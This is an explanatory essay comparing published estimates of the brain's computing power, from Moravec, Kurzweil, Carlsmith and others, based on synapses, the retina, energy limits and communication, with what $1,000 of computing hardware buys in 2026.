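Carlsmith added up the parts and got 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Three components have nearly the same range, but this isn't independent confirmation. He said he started from one operation per spike, added a margin of 10 to 100 times, and noted which complications the margin would cover.

The result also depends on counting operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond performs at least 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, even if most synapses are silent. Carlsmith saw no reason why a computer would have to update silent synapses, but many brain simulations do use fixed time steps, and he acknowledged that the assumption was "doing a lot of work".

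Taking all four methods together, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He based these probabilities on personal judgement, not a statistical model. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus among neuroscientists. He also suspected that the way he found the experts favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

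His central figure is a tenth of Kurzweil's 10^16, which makes the date only about three years earlier if computation per dollar doubles every year. The upper end of his uncertainty matters more, because a requirement of 10^21 would be 100,000 times Kurzweil's figure. Meeting it would take almost 17 more doublings, or about 22 years if computation per dollar doubles every sixteen months and more than 40 if it doubles every two and a half years.

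### The level of detail

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks. An emulation must also reproduce the brain's parts, and nobody knows how small those parts have to be. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. The table gives the levels that Carlsmith reports. The last two columns show each level's date on Kurzweil's fitted curve, and its delay relative to the least detailed level if price-performance doubles every two and a half years.

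| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s | Date on Kurzweil's curve for $1,000 | Delay at slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2020 | none |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2029 | 25 years |
| Chemical metabolism (the "metabolome") | 10^25 | 2046 | 83 years |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2051 | 100 years |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2080 | 233 years |

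These figures are very rough. Carlsmith noticed that the estimate for spiking neurons doesn't follow from the method used elsewhere in the table. Multiplying 10^15 components by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps per second gives 10^19, not 10^18. This tenfold error matters little because the estimates span 28 powers of ten.

Kurzweil's tolerance for errors in the brain estimate is justified if computation per dollar follows his accelerating curve, where raising the estimate from 10^15 to 10^25 delays the date when $1,000 buys a brain's computing power by only 26 years. On a plain exponential, which price data since 2005 support better, choosing the wrong level could move that date by most of a century.

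In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, participants put the level of detail needed for emulation somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, or between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Most of that range is well above Carlsmith's. The participants were interested in emulation, so they weren't a representative sample of neuroscientists. They were also answering a different question from Carlsmith's. An emulation that left out something important might fail to behave like the original brain, whereas a program that only has to perform the same tasks can use any method that works.

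### Neurons that do more than add

The main scientific objection to the low estimates is that a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Most synapses sit on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Two inputs close together on a branch can interact before their effects reach the cell body. Dendrites also produce spikes, and in one study of living animals these occurred 5 to 10 times as often as spikes in the cell body. If each branch does its own processing, then a neuron resembles a small network, and counting one operation per incoming spike misses most of its computation.

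Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure this complexity. Carlsmith discusses the 2020 version of their study, which was then a preprint. They used a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of large cell in the cortex. They fed random signals into its synapses and recorded the voltage and spikes that the model produced. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict these outputs from the inputs, to find out how large a network had to be to do this accurately.

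The network needed seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.99 at predicting spikes to the millisecond, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

The depth came mostly from one kind of synaptic receptor, NMDA. The current it lets through depends on the local voltage, and its effect lasts a relatively long time, so inputs can reinforce one another in complicated ways. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

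Carlsmith calculated the cost of the seven-layer network. For each millisecond, the first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 points in time for each of its 128 channels:

1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition

The other six layers need 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million more. The total is about 9 million pairs of operations per millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. This is almost 20,000 times the computation a Hodgkin–Huxley model needs. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times Kurzweil's figure for functional simulation and 200 times his higher figure of 10^19.

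Kurzweil's thousand calculations per transaction were meant to cover this kind of complexity, so if the network's size were typical of what a neuron requires, even his cautious estimate would be much too low. There are several reasons to doubt that it is typical. The network's designers said its size is only an upper bound, because a smaller network may work as well. They also required it to reproduce the exact timing of individual spikes and the exact voltage, and the brain may not depend on either. The inputs were random, unlike those in a living animal, and the target was a simulation whose accuracy is uncertain.

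Other researchers have got good results with much simpler models. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) approximated a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron with a two-layer network, which explained 94 per cent of the variation in its responses, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) used input patterns like those in a living brain and predicted the voltage of another simulated neuron with more than 90 per cent accuracy by summing its inputs and applying one nonlinear step. These studies used different cells and standards of accuracy, so they don't refute the seven-layer result, but they suggest that the last few per cent of accuracy may account for much of the computation in the seven-layer model.

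A network that predicts a neuron's behaviour may also be able to do things the neuron can't. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real pyramidal neuron a task the network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than they do in the simple models.

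### A limit from the shape of dendrites

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested why dendrites might add little to the computation required. Much of their processing seems to be adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear step to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they can't have more junctions where branches merge than they have inputs, which also limits the number of nonlinear steps.

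Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Suppose that each addition costs one operation and each nonlinear step ten. A neuron that just sums its inputs and applies one nonlinear step needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, and combine the results at the cell body:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations

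The neuron can now do more interesting things with only 11 per cent more computation. Even one nonlinear step for every input would increase the computation only about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out that this argument fits poorly with the rest of his estimate. It assumes that the simple neuron already processes every input at every time step, but his low figures count computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a simulation has to compute the nonlinear steps every millisecond even when no spikes arrive, 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply the computation required by 100 or 1,000. The tree argument is therefore a reason to doubt the largest estimates, but it doesn't show that the smallest ones are high enough unless a program can also skip inactive branches.

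### Whether the detail matters

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil answered the objection from complexity by claiming that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with thinking. A program can reproduce a neuron's signals without imitating how the cell repairs and feeds itself. Moravec's figure of a thousand instructions per neuron reflects a similar view, since he wanted programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons.

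Studies of some small circuits and single neurons support the view that a computer could do the same work without simulating the cells in detail. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce the rhythms that control its muscles. When researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, very different cell properties and synapse strengths produced much the same rhythm. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appears to use its complicated electrical behaviour to multiply two quantities through logarithms. A computer can multiply two numbers in one operation without simulating the cell.

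The same may be true of larger groups. In the cortex, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways. One explanation is that neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent a single quantity. Digital circuits don't have that problem and could store the quantity once. Carlsmith thought this could make the required computation much smaller than his range suggests, and said he would investigate it first if he had more time.

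He also applied the counting method to a machine whose speed is known. Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Its real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so that estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Counting synapses could likewise overstate the brain's computing power if a useful operation involves many of them.

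But the comparison doesn't show that it does. The V100's designers know that many transistors work together on each multiplication, while nobody knows the corresponding unit in the brain. Some operations that take a digital machine a lot of work may also take very little in biology. An analogue circuit can add two currents by joining their wires, and a neuron may use chemical reactions that a computer could imitate only with a lot of arithmetic. A count based on too simple a model could therefore be too low.

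Failed simulations don't settle the question either. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, yet no simulated worm behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. The obstacle is that researchers don't know enough about how each cell responds, not a lack of computing power. Even at 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating all 302 would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the $270 graphics card of 2023 provides.

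Much of the disagreement is about which side has to prove its case. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start from simple models that have worked and want evidence that more detail is necessary, while others want evidence that any of the known complexity of cells can safely be left out. To decide between them, researchers would have to replace a circuit with a simpler model and check that the model does the circuit's job, but they don't know what that job is for most of the brain. The retina is one of the few exceptions, because researchers can control the light that enters it and record the signals that leave.

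## Brain estimates that scale up a known part, and limits from energy and communication

Scientists know roughly what the retina does, so they can compare it with a computer program that does the same job. Multiplying the computing speed the program needs by the size of the brain relative to the retina gives an estimate for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It doesn't require deciding how much arithmetic a synapse is equivalent to, but it does require that the program really do the same job as the retina and that the retina be representative of the brain.

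### Moravec's derivation from the retina

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, says it has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through three kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). The retina processes about ten images a second.

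Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion in a video image. The retina's work therefore comes to:

1,000,000 image points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by 100,000 gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the brain.

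These numbers are all rough. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, allowed "a few hundred" instructions per detection, which could triple the result. He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". In a later article he compared the weights of the brain and the retina's circuitry, which he took to be 0.02 grams, and got a ratio of 75,000. Sarpeshkar put the retina at 0.4 grams, which would reduce the ratio to about 4,000 and the brain's computing power to 4 × 10^12.

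In 1988 Moravec had started from the same 10^9 for the retina but reached only 10^13 for the brain, a ratio of 10,000. He later recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons. The brain's 100 billion neurons are only 1,000 times as many as all the cells in the retina, but leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells brings the ratio closer to 10,000.

For the 1998 estimate he switched to scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that evolution could replace one large neuron with several small ones that together use about as much energy and material. On that view, tissue volume is a better guide to computing power than neuron count.

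### Chess and memory as checks

Moravec tested his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were about equally strong. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, adds that hardly anyone else could manage that efficiency.

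This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The figure of one thirtieth is Deep Blue's speed divided by the brain estimate Moravec wanted to check. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 would fit the match equally well if Kasparov's efficiency were about 1 in 6,700. Human efficiency can be far lower than that. Moravec put our ability to do general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second.

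His other check used the ratio of memory to speed in general-purpose computers, which had been about one megabyte per MIPS throughout the history of computing. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which corresponds to 100 million MIPS at that ratio.

But the ratio reflects what buyers want. A machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its whole memory, which suits people who are waiting for an answer. Moravec acknowledged that machines built for other purposes have different ratios. Audio and video processors have many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes for each MIPS. The agreement may therefore be a coincidence.

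### Kurzweil's estimates from other regions

In chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil combined Moravec's estimate with two others. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written programs that imitate parts of the auditory system, and estimated that matching the human ability to locate sounds takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil attributed this task to 0.1 per cent of the brain. The other estimate came from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

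The table adds two estimates from 2019 by the technology researcher Eric Drexler, which Carlsmith reports without having checked them.

| Task or region | Calculations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds (Watts) | 10^11 | 0.1 per cent | 10^14 |
| Part of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10^8 | 10,000 of 10^11 neurons | 10^15 |
| Recognising speech (Drexler) | 10^9 | more than 0.1 per cent | 10^12 or less |
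| Translating one sentence per second (Drexler) | 10^11 | 1 per cent | 10^13 |

Kurzweil's own estimates therefore ranged from 10^14 to 10^15. He chose 10^16 as a more conservative figure because research into how brain regions work was at an early stage. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he returned to about 10^14, assuming that the cortex contains 300 million "pattern recognisers", each running 100 cycles a second at 3,000 calculations per cycle.

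The estimate based on the cerebellum depends heavily on the method of scaling. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, 80 per cent of the brain's total, but only about 10 per cent of its mass. At 10,000 calculations per neuron per second, it would need 7 × 10^14 calculations per second. If it does a tenth of the brain's computing, in line with its mass, the whole brain needs 7 × 10^15 instead of 10^15. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 then has almost no safety margin.

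### What the retina does besides detecting edges

Moravec's program does only part of the retina's job. The retina also compensates for its own delay by anticipating where a moving object will be. When a regular series of flashes stops, some cells signal the missing flash. The retina adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, and it suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The estimate of 10^9 is therefore probably too low for everything the retina does.

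Recent models give some idea of how much too low the estimate might be. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that ganglion cells produce in response to films of natural scenes. Carlsmith calculated how much computation two of these networks need.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer network. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina's own responses. Predicting one cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, but most of that is for the first layer, which many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, each cell requires about 10^7 FLOP/s. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, which feeds earlier results back into later calculations. It captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variation and takes roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per cell.

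Moravec's figure amounts to 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell. The networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many, or 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells.

Carlsmith doubted that the retina's additional functions could explain such an increase. He thought it plausible that these networks, like the seven-layer model of a single neuron, are larger than the task requires. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. That is half of what the three-layer retina model uses, although each photograph contains 60 times as many values as the model's small black-and-white images.

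The models could also be too simple. They have been run on only a narrow range of scenes, and they don't adapt to changes in light. The three-layer network imitates salamander cells, which may differ from human ones.

### Scaling by mass, neurons or synapses

The choice of scale adds more uncertainty. The table shows Carlsmith's results for each way of comparing the brain with the retina.

| Scale | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the three-layer model's 10^13 | From the recurrent model's 10^14 |
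|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Changing the quantity used to scale up from the retina to the brain can alter the result by a factor of 1,000, and changing the model of the retina can alter it by a factor of 100,000. Moravec's 10^14 is the highest result from scaling his starting figure by mass or volume. Sandberg objected in 1998 that volumes aren't comparable when tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Counting synapses is also defensible, since most of the brain's signalling passes through them.

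The retina also differs from the rest of the brain. It learns less, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals mostly travel through it in one direction. It has to fit inside the eye and let light through to the cells at the back. None of these differences makes it clear whether a gram of brain does more or less computing than a gram of retina.

Moravec thought that it does less, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably made the retina's computation unusually dense. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a blog post on the cost of human-level AI, similarly treats Moravec's 10^14 as a reasonable upper bound, because much of the brain is wiring, whereas the retina is mostly circuitry. Its own guess is 10^13 to 10^14. The post also mentions that the retina doesn't learn, but this should raise the estimate for the brain.

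Several retina experts told Carlsmith they were fairly sympathetic to estimating the brain's computation by scaling up from the retina. One of them, the neuroscientist Markus Meister, didn't consider the retina especially simple compared with other circuits. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), he doubted that researchers could assign a clear function to each small region of the brain. The regions are so interconnected that a signal injected into one appears in many others. This makes it hard to repeat Moravec's comparison with tissue more typical of the brain.

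### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith tried such a comparison between the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes, and networks that label photographs. These networks resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Units in their early layers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used such a network to predict about half of the explainable variation in the spiking of V1 neurons in monkeys.

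EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its top five guesses for 95 per cent of the images in a standard test, which is roughly how well a person does. It takes about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To get from there to the whole brain, Carlsmith needed two more numbers:

whole brain = 10^10 FLOP/s × increase needed for truly human-level recognition ÷ share of the brain doing this task

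He assumed that V1 contains 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's neurons and the whole visual cortex 1 to 10 per cent.

| Estimate | Increase needed | Part of the visual cortex doing the task | Share of the brain | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 10 per cent | 0.1 to 1 per cent | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 100 times | 1 per cent | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | 10^15 to 10^16 |
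| High | 1,000 times | 1 per cent of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03 per cent | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The increases allow for weaknesses in the programs. People can name far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar photographs. When researchers tested object-recognition programs on more varied pictures of everyday objects, accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. The tenfold increase roughly matches the difference in image resolution. The hundredfold increase is the extra computation in a larger network that handles unfamiliar pictures better. For the thousandfold increase, Carlsmith admitted that he had more or less "pulled this number out of thin air".

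The share of the brain is an even bigger problem, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. In mice, the same V1 neurons respond to images and to the animal's own movements. In monkeys, the image explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in activity for only about half of the 307 neurons that Cadena and colleagues recorded. Carlsmith compares asking for the share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. Even a very small fraction may not be a sensible answer.

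The results also depend on the choice of task. A program that finds and locates several objects in a picture can use 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that program would raise all the results in the table, unless the larger task also occupies a larger share of the brain.

Carlsmith took the exercise to suggest only that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, which came from counting spikes and synapses, isn't far too low. To get well above 10^17, he would have to assume that imitating just 1 per cent of V1 takes more than 1,000 times as much computation as running EfficientNet-B2.

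In all these comparisons, an inefficient program makes the brain look more powerful than it is, while a program that does only part of the job makes it look less powerful. Better programs keep lowering the number of operations a given task needs, so a functional estimate also depends on when someone makes it.

### The limit set by the brain's energy

Physics provides another approach, which starts from the brain's energy supply. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This reduces the disorder inside the computer, but the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall. The computer must therefore release at least this much heat into its surroundings:

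minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvins:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^−21 joules

The brain uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase no more than 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The true limit is somewhat lower, because maintaining the cells takes roughly 40 per cent of the energy.

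To turn this into a limit on arithmetic, we have to assume how many bits each operation erases. The table gives three possibilities for 8-bit numbers.

| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Operations per second at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Efficient design for a digital multiplier | 512 | 10^19 |
| Ordinary digital multiplier, one bit per transistor | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

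Even the highest of these limits, about 10^21 FLOP/s, is below some of the estimates from detailed simulations. The estimate from modelling each neuron as a seven-layer network, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is about twice the limit, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for emulating the brain's chemistry, 10^25, is 10,000 times the limit. Those estimates could still be right about how much computation it takes to imitate a cell, but thinking is unlikely to depend on that much.

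Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, however, and some operations erase none. A computer that multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them along with the product can recover the other, so it loses no information. In principle, even a very long calculation can be reversible in this way. Factoring a product of two primes needs no erasure, because the product and its prime factors determine each other, yet factoring one famous number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. If the brain used reversible operations, it could do more computing than the limit seems to allow.

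Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought that the brain does not do this. They expected that matching it would take fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits it erases each second, probably by several powers of ten. At least one, the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to being reversible. Carlsmith sided with the majority, but said that their best arguments depend more on how brains and computers are built than on Landauer's principle.

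The energy used for signalling supports the majority view. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second gives at least 2 × 10^−14 joules per arrival, about 7 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. If spike arrivals are the brain's basic operations, the brain uses far more energy than the physical limit requires. Chemical processes inside the cells could still be much more efficient.

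### Moving information around the brain

Computers also have to move data between their parts, and for many problems this takes longer than the arithmetic. Engineers test how well a machine moves data by measuring how fast it can search a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges. They report the result in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) applies this measure to the brain by treating neurons as points and synapses as links:

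1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest machine on the test in late 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the range for the brain and about a thirtieth of the top.

AI Impacts described the estimate as relatively independent of those based on computation. It does measure a different ability in computers, but its figure for the brain comes from multiplying synapses by firing rates, as the spike-counting estimates do, so an error in either number affects both kinds of estimate.

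The comparison assumes that following one link is equivalent to passing on one spike. It also assumes the two networks are similar, although each neuron has thousands of connections and each point in the test has about 32. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. If anything, the brain's many short connections should make it easier to simulate than a random network.

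Sequoia can also be used to convert TEPS into FLOP/s. It performed about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the standard arithmetic test for supercomputers, or roughly 700 operations for every link it could follow. A computer with the same ratio and enough TEPS to match a brain would do about 10^16 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is near or above Kurzweil's figure, but it is the capacity of the machine someone would have to buy, not the amount of arithmetic the brain does. If communication is the bottleneck, much of that capacity would be idle.

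Communication could therefore delay the $1,000 brain even if arithmetic becomes cheap enough. In 2015, AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain's TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. It guessed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, which would lower the cost to $100 an hour in seven to thirteen years. But a $1,000 computer that lasts three years costs only about 4 cents an hour. At that growth rate, a machine that cheap would match the brain's TEPS between about 2035 and 2042. AI Impacts was quite unsure of the growth rate, so these dates are very rough.

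Carlsmith discussed communication only briefly and did not vet the published estimates, but he did cover a related argument about single neurons. If a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each receives one spike a second, timed to the nearest millisecond, then each spike arrives in one of 1,000 possible time slots and so conveys about 10 bits. The neuron therefore takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and sends out perhaps 10.

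Some experts told him that such small flows of information suggest a simple relationship between a neuron's inputs and its output. He thought this might well be a good argument, but nobody had worked out how many FLOP/s it implies. Factoring is again a counterexample, because turning one short number into two others takes an enormous amount of computation. Neurons probably don't do anything like that, but we can't rule it out from the number of bits alone.

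### Upper bounds and best guesses

These figures answer different questions, and only some of them are meant as estimates of how much computing the brain needs.

| Source | Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 instructions per second | best guess |
| Kurzweil, from several regions | 10^16 calculations per second | deliberately high guess |
| Carlsmith, from networks that model the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s | weak evidence for higher figures |
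| Carlsmith, from image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | illustration with partly invented inputs |
| Carlsmith, from Landauer's limit | about 10^21 FLOP/s | upper bound, unless the brain computes reversibly |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | lower bound on the communication needed to simulate neural connections and firing |

The functional estimates alone run from 10^12 to 10^20. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys the lowest of them in about 2010 and the highest in about 2034. If price-performance doubles only every two and a half years, going from the lowest to the highest takes 66 years.

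## What $1,000 buys in 2026, measured against the brain estimates

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing this by the length of the numbers, in bits, gives ordinary operations. For $1,000, the results are:

1,000 × 1.4 × 10^12 / 16 = 9 × 10^13 operations per second with 16-bit numbers

1,000 × 1.4 × 10^12 / 8 = 1.8 × 10^14 operations per second with 8-bit numbers

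Nobody can spend $1,000 this way, because Epoch AI put the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, and $1,000 would pay for one twenty-sixth of a chip. Google's TPU v6e offered more computation, about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $1,000, but only at the price Google paid its suppliers.

### A graphics card at its street price

Someone with $1,000 to spend can buy a consumer graphics card. Kampman, in *Grab this RTX 5070 for just $799*, a shopping column for the website Tom's Hardware, gives the lowest price he had seen for that Nvidia card in the last week of November 2026. Two days earlier, the lowest price in Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026) was $839.99. The specifications that NVIDIA published for the card give a peak speed of 246.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At $799, that works out as:

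2.469 × 10^14 × 1,000 / 799 = 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000

The next card up, the RTX 5070 Ti, provides almost the same computing power per dollar. It cost $1,199 in Tom's Hardware's *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (2026), which works out to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000.

AMD's rival card looks better by its specifications. AMD's *Radeon RX 9070 XT* page lists 389 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Bendle (2026), in *AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT graphics card drops to just $649*, found it at that price in early June. That is 6 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000, but graphics cards became more expensive over the rest of the year.

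The table compares three of these results with the main brain estimates.

| Brain figure (per second) | Source | AI chips, 16-bit | AI chips, 8-bit | RTX 5070, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988; low end of Carlsmith's range | reached 9 times over | reached 18 times over | reached 31 times over |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | just short | reached 1.8 times over | reached 3 times over |
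| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 11 times short | 6 times short | 3 times short |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, functional simulation | 110 times short | 57 times short | 32 times short |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 110,000 times short | 57,000 times short | 32,000 times short |

Measured by peak 8-bit speed, $1,000 in 2026 buys enough computing power to match Moravec's estimate for the brain but not Kurzweil's. Reaching Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second would take 41 RTX 5070 cards, costing about $32,000.

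Kurzweil's fitted formula gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for 2026, some 350 times the card's rate. The card matches the formula's value for 2018. Inflation explains a little of the gap, because he used constant dollars and US prices have almost doubled since 2001. Adjusting for inflation would roughly halve the card's shortfalls but still leave it below 10^15 calculations per second.

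Kurzweil's next milestone is even further away. In the 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 of computing to match about a thousand human brains by 2030. At his figure for one brain, that is 2 × 10^19 calculations per second, or 65,000 times what the RTX 5070 offers for the same money. Computation per dollar would have to double about every three months to reach that level by the end of 2030.

### Rising prices in 2026

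Computation per dollar fell in 2026 for people buying a graphics card. At Nvidia's list price of $749 for the RTX 5070 Ti, $1,000 bought 4.7 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, but at the November sale price it bought 38 per cent less. Even the sale price was a discount, since the card had recently been selling for almost double its list price.

Prices for the more powerful RTX 5080 also rose, though unevenly. Over about a year, TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* page recorded a low of $1,303 and a high of $1,827, only four days apart in January. The price was $1,666 in mid-August and above $2,000 by late November.

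Tom's Hardware's *Best Cyber Monday 2026 gaming GPU deals* (2026) attributes higher prices to the worldwide construction of AI data centres, which has reduced the supply of consumer cards. In Kurzweil's model, more spending on computing makes computation per dollar grow faster. That may happen over decades, as engineers develop better chips, but over one year the extra demand raised the price of existing chips.

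### Number format and what counts as an operation

The result for the same card at the same price varies by a factor of 32, depending on which line of the specifications we use.

| Type of calculation on the RTX 5070 | Peak speed (trillion per second) | For $1,000 at $799 a card | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 30.9 | 3.9 × 10^13 | 260 times |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 123.5 | 1.5 × 10^14 | 65 times |
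| 8-bit, matrix units | 246.9 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 32 times |
| 4-bit, matrix units | 493.9 | 6.2 × 10^14 | 16 times |
| 4-bit, matrix units, with sparsity | 987.8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8 times |

$1,000 can buy 10^15 operations per second only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, and it can't buy 10^16 in any number format. Carlsmith thought 8-bit numbers were adequate for synapses, but 4-bit numbers would be enough under some of the estimates he reports.

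Counting the speedup from sparsity is harder to justify. Carlsmith's lower brain figures already leave out silent synapses, so counting operations that the card skips would make the comparison inconsistent.

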